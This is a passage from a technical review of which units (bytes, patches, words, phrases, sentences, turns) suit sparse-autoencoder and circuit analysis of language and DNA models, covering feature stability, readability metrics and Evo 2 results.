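Their solution is a schema, an ordered list of labelled spans that together cover the prompt. "War" and "Black Plague" both belong to the span "Subject", whatever their lengths. The score of an edge between two spans is the sum over all the matching token-level edges, averaged over the examples in the dataset $D$:

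$$g_{\mathcal S}(e)=\frac{1}{|D|}\sum_{x\in D}\;\sum_{e'\in f_x(e)}g_x(e')$$

Here $f_x(e)$ is the set of token-level edges in example $x$ that correspond to edge $e$ in the schema. Der and colleagues' turn-level attribution graphs also connect spans of unequal length, though they trace features in a single conversation.

Haklay and colleagues tested circuits in GPT-2 and Llama 3 8B on three tasks: completing the year, working out who receives an object in a sentence, and choosing which of two professions a pronoun refers to. They measured how often each circuit predicted the same token as the full model. Position-aware circuits reached high agreement with far fewer edges than ordinary ones, and with orders of magnitude fewer on the year task.

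The language model Claude 3.5 Sonnet can write the schemas. It looks at several samples of prompts, proposes three schemas and merges them into one, which must fit at least 80% of the sampled prompts. It then assigns every token to a span. Haklay and colleagues discard examples where the spans are out of order or a token has no single label, and repeat the process if this removes more than 10% of the dataset. Three attempts were usually enough. Llama 3 70B and GPT-4o did not meet these requirements.

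Schemas written from the text alone gave worse circuits than schemas that also used information about the model. To make the latter, Haklay and colleagues marked the tokens with above-average gradient scores and told Claude to give a token its own span if it was important in many examples. These schemas did about as well as ones that people had designed, and sometimes better. In the year task, for example, Claude used only the text at first and put all four digits of a starting year such as "1741" in one span, as most readers would. With the gradient scores, it separated the last two digits, as the human designers had. Those two digits need their own unit because the model has to compare them with its answer.

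The method requires all examples to contain the same spans in the same order, so it can't combine sentences with different word orders. Adding scores within a span also brings back the original two problems on a smaller scale. Positive and negative scores can still cancel inside "Black Plague", and the sum favours long spans because two spans of three tokens each can have nine connections between them, while two single tokens have one. Comparing the sum with the largest absolute score in each span would show whether either problem affects the result.

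Schemas could work well for byte-level models, because "war" might be one patch in one prompt and two in another. But edge scores compare two runs position by position, so the researcher would first have to deal with moving boundaries. Changing "1741" to "1701" keeps the number of bytes the same but may change the number of patches in BLT. Running the altered prompt with the original's boundaries keeps the positions matched. Comparing the output with that from a run using the altered prompt's own boundaries would show how much this constraint changes the behaviour the circuit is supposed to explain.

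## Which candidate units give stable and readable features?

Suppose an SAE trained on a byte-level model's patches has a feature for cats. A researcher would want to know whether a second SAE learns the same feature, whether the feature persists when the patch boundaries change, whether it responds to text that describes a cat in different words, and whether its label is right. Researchers have studied most of these questions in models with tokenizers, and DNA models offer a further check.

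### What does it mean for a feature to be stable?

A feature is stable if it reappears when something else changes. Three changes matter here:

- A new training seed changes the random numbers that set the SAE's starting weights. The model and the training text stay the same.
- A new segmentation changes the boundaries between units but not the text.
- A new wording changes the text but keeps its content.

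A feature should sometimes disappear when the text changes. If "the kittens sat quietly" replaces "the cats sat quietly", a feature for the word "cats" should stop responding, while a feature for animals should keep responding. But retraining the SAE with a new seed changes nothing about the model, so a feature that disappears after retraining depends at least partly on the SAE's training.

SAE features come in no fixed order, so comparing two SAEs means searching for each feature's counterpart. If $f_i$ is a feature direction in one SAE and $g_j$ a direction in the other, the similarity of the best match is

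$$s_i=\max_j\cos(f_i,g_j)$$

Most studies treat a value of 0.7 or more as the same feature. When only the text or its boundaries change, a researcher can keep one SAE and compare the sets of active features, $A$ and $B$, by their Jaccard similarity:

$$J=\frac{|A\cap B|}{|A\cup B|}$$

If two texts activate 100 features each and share 60 of them, $J$ is 60/140, or 0.43.

### Do the same features return with a new seed?

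The features a sparse autoencoder (SAE) learns often depend on its random seed. In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) trained two SAEs with about 32,000 features each on Pythia 160M, using the same text in the same order. They then paired each feature in one SAE with exactly one in the other to maximize average similarity. They counted a feature as shared if its encoder and decoder vectors both led to the same partner with a similarity of at least 0.7. By this measure, 42% of the features were shared, and 30% were for a larger SAE on Llama 3 8B. Adding seeds increases the overlap slowly. With nine SAEs on the Pythia model, about 35% of the features in any one still appeared in none of the others.

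In *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) trained 96 SAEs on one layer of GPT-2, enough to estimate how often each feature reappears across SAEs. They call a feature stable if at least 95% of the other SAEs contain a match and unstable if at most 5% do. By this definition, 52% of the features were stable and 10% were unstable. Removing a set of stable features damaged reconstruction and prediction more than removing four times as many unstable ones.

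The automatic labels of the two groups also differ. Unstable features tend to have labels about spelling, such as "the substring 'Tor' at the start of words". A typical label for a stable feature is "the phrase 'so as to' and similar constructions". The word "substring" appears in 38.9% of labels for unstable features and 11.3% of labels for stable ones, while "phrase" appears in 4.1% and 32.0%, respectively.

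Roughly two thirds of the spelling features in this comparison are stable, compared with 98% of the phrase features. The comparison covers 1,020 unstable features and 6,547 stable ones, and about 400 of the unstable features and 740 of the stable ones have "substring" in their labels. Spelling features make up a larger share of the unstable group, but most of them are stable because the stable group is much larger. This is good evidence that features which respond to phrases tend to be stable. But all of these features come from activations at single tokens, so the result doesn't show that training an SAE on whole phrases would make its features more stable.

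Gerasimov and colleagues found that the unstable features occupy much the same region of activation space in every SAE, even though the individual directions differ, so they are not simply noise. Similarly, many different pairs of axes can describe the same sheet of paper. In an artificial dataset where 20 of the true features lay in a single plane, the features that SAEs learned in that plane reappeared only about 25% of the time, while the others reappeared almost always. In such cases, it may be better to study the whole region than any one feature in it.

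Stability also depends heavily on the SAE's settings. Lim, Dasari and colleagues (2026), in *Neighbor Crowding Predicts Feature Stability in Sparse Autoencoders*, trained SAEs on Pythia 70M with three seeds and counted a feature as stable if both other SAEs contained a match. The share of stable features was 64% with a sparsity budget of 64, 56% with 128, and 3% with 256. A budget of 256 is extreme for activations of 512 numbers, and most features in that SAE were hardly ever active. But Gerasimov and colleagues saw a milder decline in GPT-2, from 62% stable at a budget of 32 to 50% at 80.

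A budget per byte and a budget per patch constrain the same text differently. If an SAE trained on patches turned out more stable than one trained on bytes, the budget alone might be the reason. A fair comparison would try several budgets for each unit.

Percentages from different studies are also hard to compare because they depend on the measure and the type of SAE. *Stable and Steerable Sparse Autoencoders with Weight Regularization* (2026) reports three measures: the average best similarity, the share of features whose best match exceeds 0.7, and a stricter count like Paulo and Belrose's. The same pair of SAEs can look quite stable on the first and unstable on the third. On GPT-2, Gerasimov and colleagues found 81% of features stable in an SAE trained with a penalty on the scores, but it reconstructed activations less well than the SAEs with a fixed budget.

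Even for single words, the stability of a feature can depend on the word. *Are Single-Token Sparse Autoencoder Features Causally Necessary?* (2026) compared two families of SAE on Gemma 2 2B, counting the layers in which the feature for a given token was causally necessary. The two families' counts were within two layers of each other for 93% of code and mathematics tokens, such as "createElement", but for only 29% of function words. In "the cats sat quietly", a finding about "the" is therefore probably the one that most needs checking with a second SAE.

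Training many SAEs takes a lot of compute, but Lim and colleagues predicted which features were stable from six statistics of a single SAE, with an AUROC of 0.87 (0.5 is chance). How often a feature is active gave an AUROC of only 0.61. The best single predictor was a feature's similarity to its ten nearest neighbours in the same SAE. Unexpectedly, features with close neighbours were more stable. Matched features were active on the same tokens, with a median correlation of 0.90, which eases the researchers' concern that such a feature might be matched to a neighbour of its true counterpart. A predictor fitted on Pythia 70M also worked on GPT-2 after the statistics were rescaled, with an AUROC of 0.77. Anyone using it on a byte-level model should first check it against a few extra seeds.

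### Do features survive a new segmentation?

BLT-1B is well suited to this question because a researcher can move its patch boundaries without changing its weights, as Vera Zúñiga did. A test could go as follows:

1. Choose a large text and several patch layouts with the same number of patches, such as BLT-1B's own layout, the same layout shifted by two bytes, and one that follows word boundaries as far as the number allows.
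2. Run the model on the text with each layout, and train SAEs with several different seeds on each set of patch vectors.
3. Match the features between layouts by direction, then check that matched features respond to the same words. Since the patches differ, the comparison needs a common reference point, such as the patch that contains a word's last byte.
4. Compare the match rate between layouts with the match rate between seeds within one layout.

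The last step is essential because changing the seed alone can replace half of the features. If 50% of features match between seeds and 45% match between layouts, the new segmentation loses only a tenth of the features that could have matched. If just 10% match between layouts, the features depend largely on the segmentation.

Every SAE in the test should start from different weights. *Aligned Training* (2026) attributes the reported stability of one SAE design, the Archetypal SAE, to shared starting weights rather than to the design. Shared starting weights could also make two layouts look alike.

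A low match rate could come from changes in the model's computation or from changes in how the SAE describes it. For example, moving BLT-1B's boundaries can stop it from computing a sum, and a feature for the result should then disappear. Recording the model's prediction loss under each boundary layout would help to distinguish the two causes.

As of early December 2026, no one appears to have published this test, but researchers have developed ways to vary the segmentation for models with tokenizers. *Broken Tokens?* (2025) gave models unusual tokenizations of ordinary text and found that the models still performed well. *Language Models are not Equally Robust to Non-Canonical Tokenization across Languages* (2026) samples evenly from all the tokenizations of a text by weighting each possible next piece by the number of ways to tokenize the rest. For example, if the vocabulary contains every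 substring of "cat", the word has four tokenizations. Two begin with "c", one begins with "ca", and one is the whole word, so the method picks these first pieces with probabilities of 1/2, 1/4 and 1/4.

Sampling patch layouts this way would need a fixed number of patches, because if every layout were equally likely, half of the possible positions would have a boundary. Patches would then average about two bytes, roughly half of BLT-1B's usual length.

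The closest published result for SAE features comes from Serbian, which uses both the Latin and Cyrillic alphabets. A tokenizer divides the same sentence into entirely different tokens in each script. *One Language, Two Scripts* (Karne, 2026) compares the features active at the last token of sentences written in both scripts, using 30 sets of sentences and five Gemma 3 models. The last column converts each average into the number of features two sentences would share if each activated 100.

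| Sentences compared | Jaccard similarity | Features shared, of 100 |
|---|---|---|
| Same sentence, different script | 0.58 | 73 |
| Paraphrase, same script | 0.54 | 70 |
| Paraphrase, different script | 0.47 | 64 |
| Unrelated, different script | 0.28 | 44 |

The features clearly reflect more than spelling. Karne also concludes that changing the script matters less than paraphrasing, but a gap of 0.04 is small for 30 sets of sentences, and the average for paraphrases includes English. Model size makes a bigger difference. In the smallest model, the same sentence in different scripts scored 0.50 and unrelated sentences scored 0.42. In the largest, they scored 0.65 and 0.21.

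Karne kept the number of tokens similar in the two scripts, so this tests which pieces the model receives, not how many. BLT would provide a harder test because the same sentence would be nearly twice as long in Cyrillic, where most Serbian letters take two bytes instead of the one they take in the Latin alphabet.

Karne's paraphrases and the reasoning test without cue words in *Beyond Token Scale* also provide some evidence about whether features depend on wording. In the reasoning test, a feature trained on whole chunks did better. In both studies, the features that survived these tests came from activations that can hold information about a whole sentence or more.

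### What do readability scores measure?

A feature is readable if people can describe what it responds to. Researchers usually score this by testing how well an automatically generated label predicts the feature's activity, commonly through detection or fuzzing. In detection, a judge sees the label and a passage and decides whether the feature is active anywhere in the passage. In fuzzing, some of the passage's tokens are highlighted, and the judge decides whether those are the ones where the feature is active.

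Detection and fuzzing use different units. Suppose a byte-level feature is active only at the "y" of "quietly" and has the label "the word quietly". The label would score perfectly on detection but might score lower on fuzzing, because it describes the whole word and only the "y" is highlighted. Researchers should therefore convert the highlights to a common span, such as the word, before comparing scores for bytes and patches.

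A high score doesn't show that the model has learned anything. In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) trained SAEs on Pythia models with up to 6.9 billion parameters and on copies with randomized weights. The fuzzing scores for the trained and random versions overlapped in the largest model and were further apart in the smallest ones. Scores fell to near chance only when Heap and colleagues gave each token a new random vector every time it occurred.

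This is probably because a random network still turns the same token into similar vectors. An SAE can then find a feature for "cats", and the label "the word cats" will be accurate. To check this, Heap and colleagues used entropy to measure how widely each feature's activity spreads over different tokens. Entropy is 0 bits for a feature active on one token and 2 bits for one spread evenly over four. Later layers of trained models had features with higher entropy, while features in random models were mostly active on only one or a few tokens.

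This check needs changing for byte-level models. A feature active only at the last byte of "cats", "dogs" and "birds" responds to three different words but would score 0, because all three end in "s". A feature active equally at all four letters of "cats" would score 2 bits, although it responds to only one word. Measuring the spread over words instead of bytes would fix both problems.

Raters can also agree on uninteresting features. In the blind ratings by Dooms and Wilhelm, Tokenized SAE features were more meaningful than ordinary SAE features but only about as consistent, so a consistency score alone would not have shown the improvement.

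A feature can also track a concept well but have the wrong label. *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (2025) describes a feature that identifies text about Italy almost perfectly (AUC 0.989), but whose automatic label is "names of researchers and scientific authors". A researcher who searched the labels for countries would not find it.

Readability and stability are separate properties, so it makes sense to test both. Comparing SAEs trained with different seeds can reveal instability even when a feature's label scores well. Paulo and Belrose found a feature for abbreviated country names in the citations of US Supreme Court cases. Its label scored 0.865 for detection, but its similarity to the matched feature in the other SAE was only 0.10. Gerasimov and colleagues tested a version of GPT-2 with random weights and found that many features still had high detection scores, but very few were stable.

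### Can DNA provide an independent check?

People who judge features in text also have opinions about where units begin and end. DNA is a useful comparison because it has no spaces or punctuation, and biologists have annotated many of its regions for reasons unrelated to language models. *EvoLen* (Huang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) points out that without such separators, tokenizing DNA is a modelling decision. The annotated regions vary widely in length. Binding sites, where proteins attach to control a gene, usually have 6 to 12 nucleotides, while viral insertions called prophages can have tens of thousands.

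*Genome modelling and design across all domains of life with Evo 2* (2026) introduces Evo 2, a model that processes one nucleotide at a time and was trained on 9 trillion of them. According to Goodfire's *Interpreting Evo 2*, the company and the Arc Institute, a research organisation, trained an SAE on one of the model's layers. Each activation belongs to a single nucleotide, yet the SAE has features for much longer regions. One is active across the coding parts of human genes, which lie within exons (the stretches that remain after a cell cuts out the introns between them). Another is active across introns. Two more are active at the edges of exons, one on the first bases and one on the last base. Evo 2 predicts each nucleotide from those before it, so in a gene that it processes forwards, the last-base feature has to activate before the model has processed any bases beyond the exon.

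The exon and intron features also matched exons and introns in the woolly mammoth genome, which was not in Evo 2's training data. This test is important because the researchers found the features by searching the SAE's 32,768 features for those most active in a given kind of region. With that many candidates, some will match a region well by chance on the data used for the search.

How good the match looks depends on the unit of scoring. *Sparse Autoencoders Reveal Interpretable Structure in Small Gene Language Models*, the study of HyenaDNA, gives every nucleotide in a binding site the same label and calculates precision, recall and F1 over nucleotides. Goodfire uses domain F1, which counts nucleotides for precision but whole regions for recall, so a region counts as found if even one of its nucleotides is active. The table shows two hypothetical features in a stretch of DNA with ten binding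 sites of ten nucleotides each. Both features are active only within binding sites, so both have a precision of 100%.

| Feature | Recall by nucleotide | F1 by nucleotide | Recall by region | Domain F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Active at one nucleotide in every site | 10% | 18% | 100% | 100% |
| Active throughout five of the sites | 50% | 67% | 50% | 67% |

The two scores rank the features in opposite order. The first feature is better for finding binding sites, and the second is better for showing how far they extend. Counting by region also favours long regions. A feature active at a random 1% of nucleotides would find about 10% of ten-nucleotide sites but 78% of 150-nucleotide exons, though its precision would be poor. The same choice of score arises for a byte-level feature that responds at one letter of a word.

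In the HyenaDNA study, the features for binding sites and single nucleotides had fairly high precision, but their recall varied. *Sparse Autoencoders Reveal Interpretable Structure in Small Gene Language Models* attributes the variation for binding sites to their complexity and redundancy. The site annotations are predictions from short sequence patterns, so a feature could match them by responding to a string without representing what the site does.

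*Interpreting Genomic Language Models using Sparse Autoencoders* provides the broadest result, testing Evo 2 on 55 kinds of annotation. SAE features matched 42 of them better than the model's raw activations did, and 26 had an F1 above 0.7. Training the SAE on longer sequences improved the results for human DNA. A small reading unit can therefore support features for much longer regions, as long as the activations contain enough context.

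The match isn't always reliable, as *LAMBDA* found for Evo 2's prophage feature. *SAE-RNA* (Kim and Nam, 2026), which trained SAEs on a model of RNA, describes several general limits. Interpreting a feature depends on good annotations. In a long sequence, an isolated peak may be a real pattern or just noise, and there is no agreed way to adjust for length. The activation threshold and the method of combining activations across positions can change which features seem important.

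Choosing units by function may also help a DNA model perform well. Ordinary byte-pair encoding splits the binding site "TAATTAA" and joins part of it to neighbouring bases. Huang and colleagues' tokenizer, EvoLen, favours sequences that evolution has preserved, and at their main vocabulary size it kept 27.4% more known binding patterns whole. A model trained with it did better than the baseline on 11 of 15 groups of tasks, though EvoLen also favours longer tokens, which may explain part of the gain. Morphological alignment has shown no such benefit for text.

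### How do the candidate units compare?

The table combines evidence from all the earlier experiments. An empty cell means no published evidence was found. The evidence on models comes from models with tokenizers, except for the DNA results and the first three entries in the column on building units.

| Unit | Agreement on boundaries | Evidence that models build the unit | Evidence on its features | Stability |
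|---|---|---|---|---|
| Byte | Exact | Supplied as input | In DNA, features for single nucleotides and for long regions | |
| Patch | Exact for one model and setting, but the same word can fall differently | Moving BLT-1B's boundaries changes its accuracy on sums by over 30 points | | |
| Morpheme | Good for regular endings, disputed for forms like "sat" | Letter-based models mark some prefixes and suffixes | | |
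| Word | Spaces settle most cases in English, but linguists' tests conflict | Deleting whole-word updates in Llama 2 lowers accuracy on capitals from 88% to 41% | Many features for single words | Seeds: mixed, and poor for function words across SAE types |
| Fixed phrase | No general test | Llama models erase the separate tokens of some names and phrases | Many features with "phrase" in their labels | Seeds: very good in GPT-2 |
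| Sentence or reasoning step | Punctuation settles most cases | Editing activations at the ends of steps changes how much a model reflects | Better than token features on two of three tests of correctness and logic | Wording: 0.54 for paraphrases, 0.28 for unrelated sentences |
| Turn | Exact, from the chat format | | Preferred to token features in 49% to 83% of comparisons, depending on the judge | |

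The word is the best starting point for questions about meaning in a language like English. The causal evidence is strongest for words, since removing a model's whole-word representation makes its answers worse. Attention patterns observed by Wang and colleagues suggest that byte-level models build similar representations. The main doubt is that many English words are also single tokens, so some features researchers describe as word features may only be token features. The case for words is also weaker in languages with very long words or without spaces.

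Fixed phrases have the most stable features, but their boundaries are the least usable because nobody can yet divide a text into phrases reliably. Even Feucht and colleagues' method misses most multi-token words. Researchers can still use phrases when labeling features. If a feature responds at "beans" only in "spill the beans", its label should cover the whole idiom, regardless of where the activation was recorded. In automatic labels, "phrase" can also mean a flexible construction, such as "so as to" and its variants.

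Sentences and reasoning steps are better suited to studying what a passage says or whether an argument holds together. They are the only units in the table that have been tested across different wordings, and their boundaries are easy to find. That test used activations from the last token of each sentence, so it supports reading activations at the end of a sentence more than averaging them over the sentence. A sentence is too coarse to show which word changed the model's answer.

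Turns are convenient for summarising long conversations and have clear starting points. But there is no direct evidence that a model treats a turn as a unit, and no test of whether turn-level features reappear with a new seed. Turns are more useful for choosing which conversations to read than for explaining what the model did in them.

Morphemes are the weakest candidate for a general unit, because people disagree about where many of them begin and end, and models' own units seldom match them. They are still good targets for probes when the question is about grammar. A probe for plurals can include both "cats" and "mice" without anyone deciding which letters of "mice" mark the plural.

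Patches are the right unit for some questions even if nobody can read their features. For example, a researcher has to know whether a patch started before the answer to find out why BLT-1B gets a sum wrong. The two cells in that row are empty only because no one has checked. Until someone does, a label for a patch feature should include the patch setting and an example of the same word under another setting.

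Bytes are best for spelling, consistent with Edman and Fraser's results on manipulating characters. They also work well for storing results, because a researcher can later combine byte positions into any longer span but can't recover scores for individual bytes from a score for a whole sentence. Features found by reading activations at the smallest unit can still be described at a larger scale, as with the exon features in Evo 2.

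The same sentence can therefore need different units for different questions. With "the cats sat quietly", for example, a researcher would read the model's activations at the bytes to test whether it represents that the sentence contains a "q", at the end of "cats" to test whether it represents more than one cat, and at the end of the sentence to test whether it represents a calm scene.
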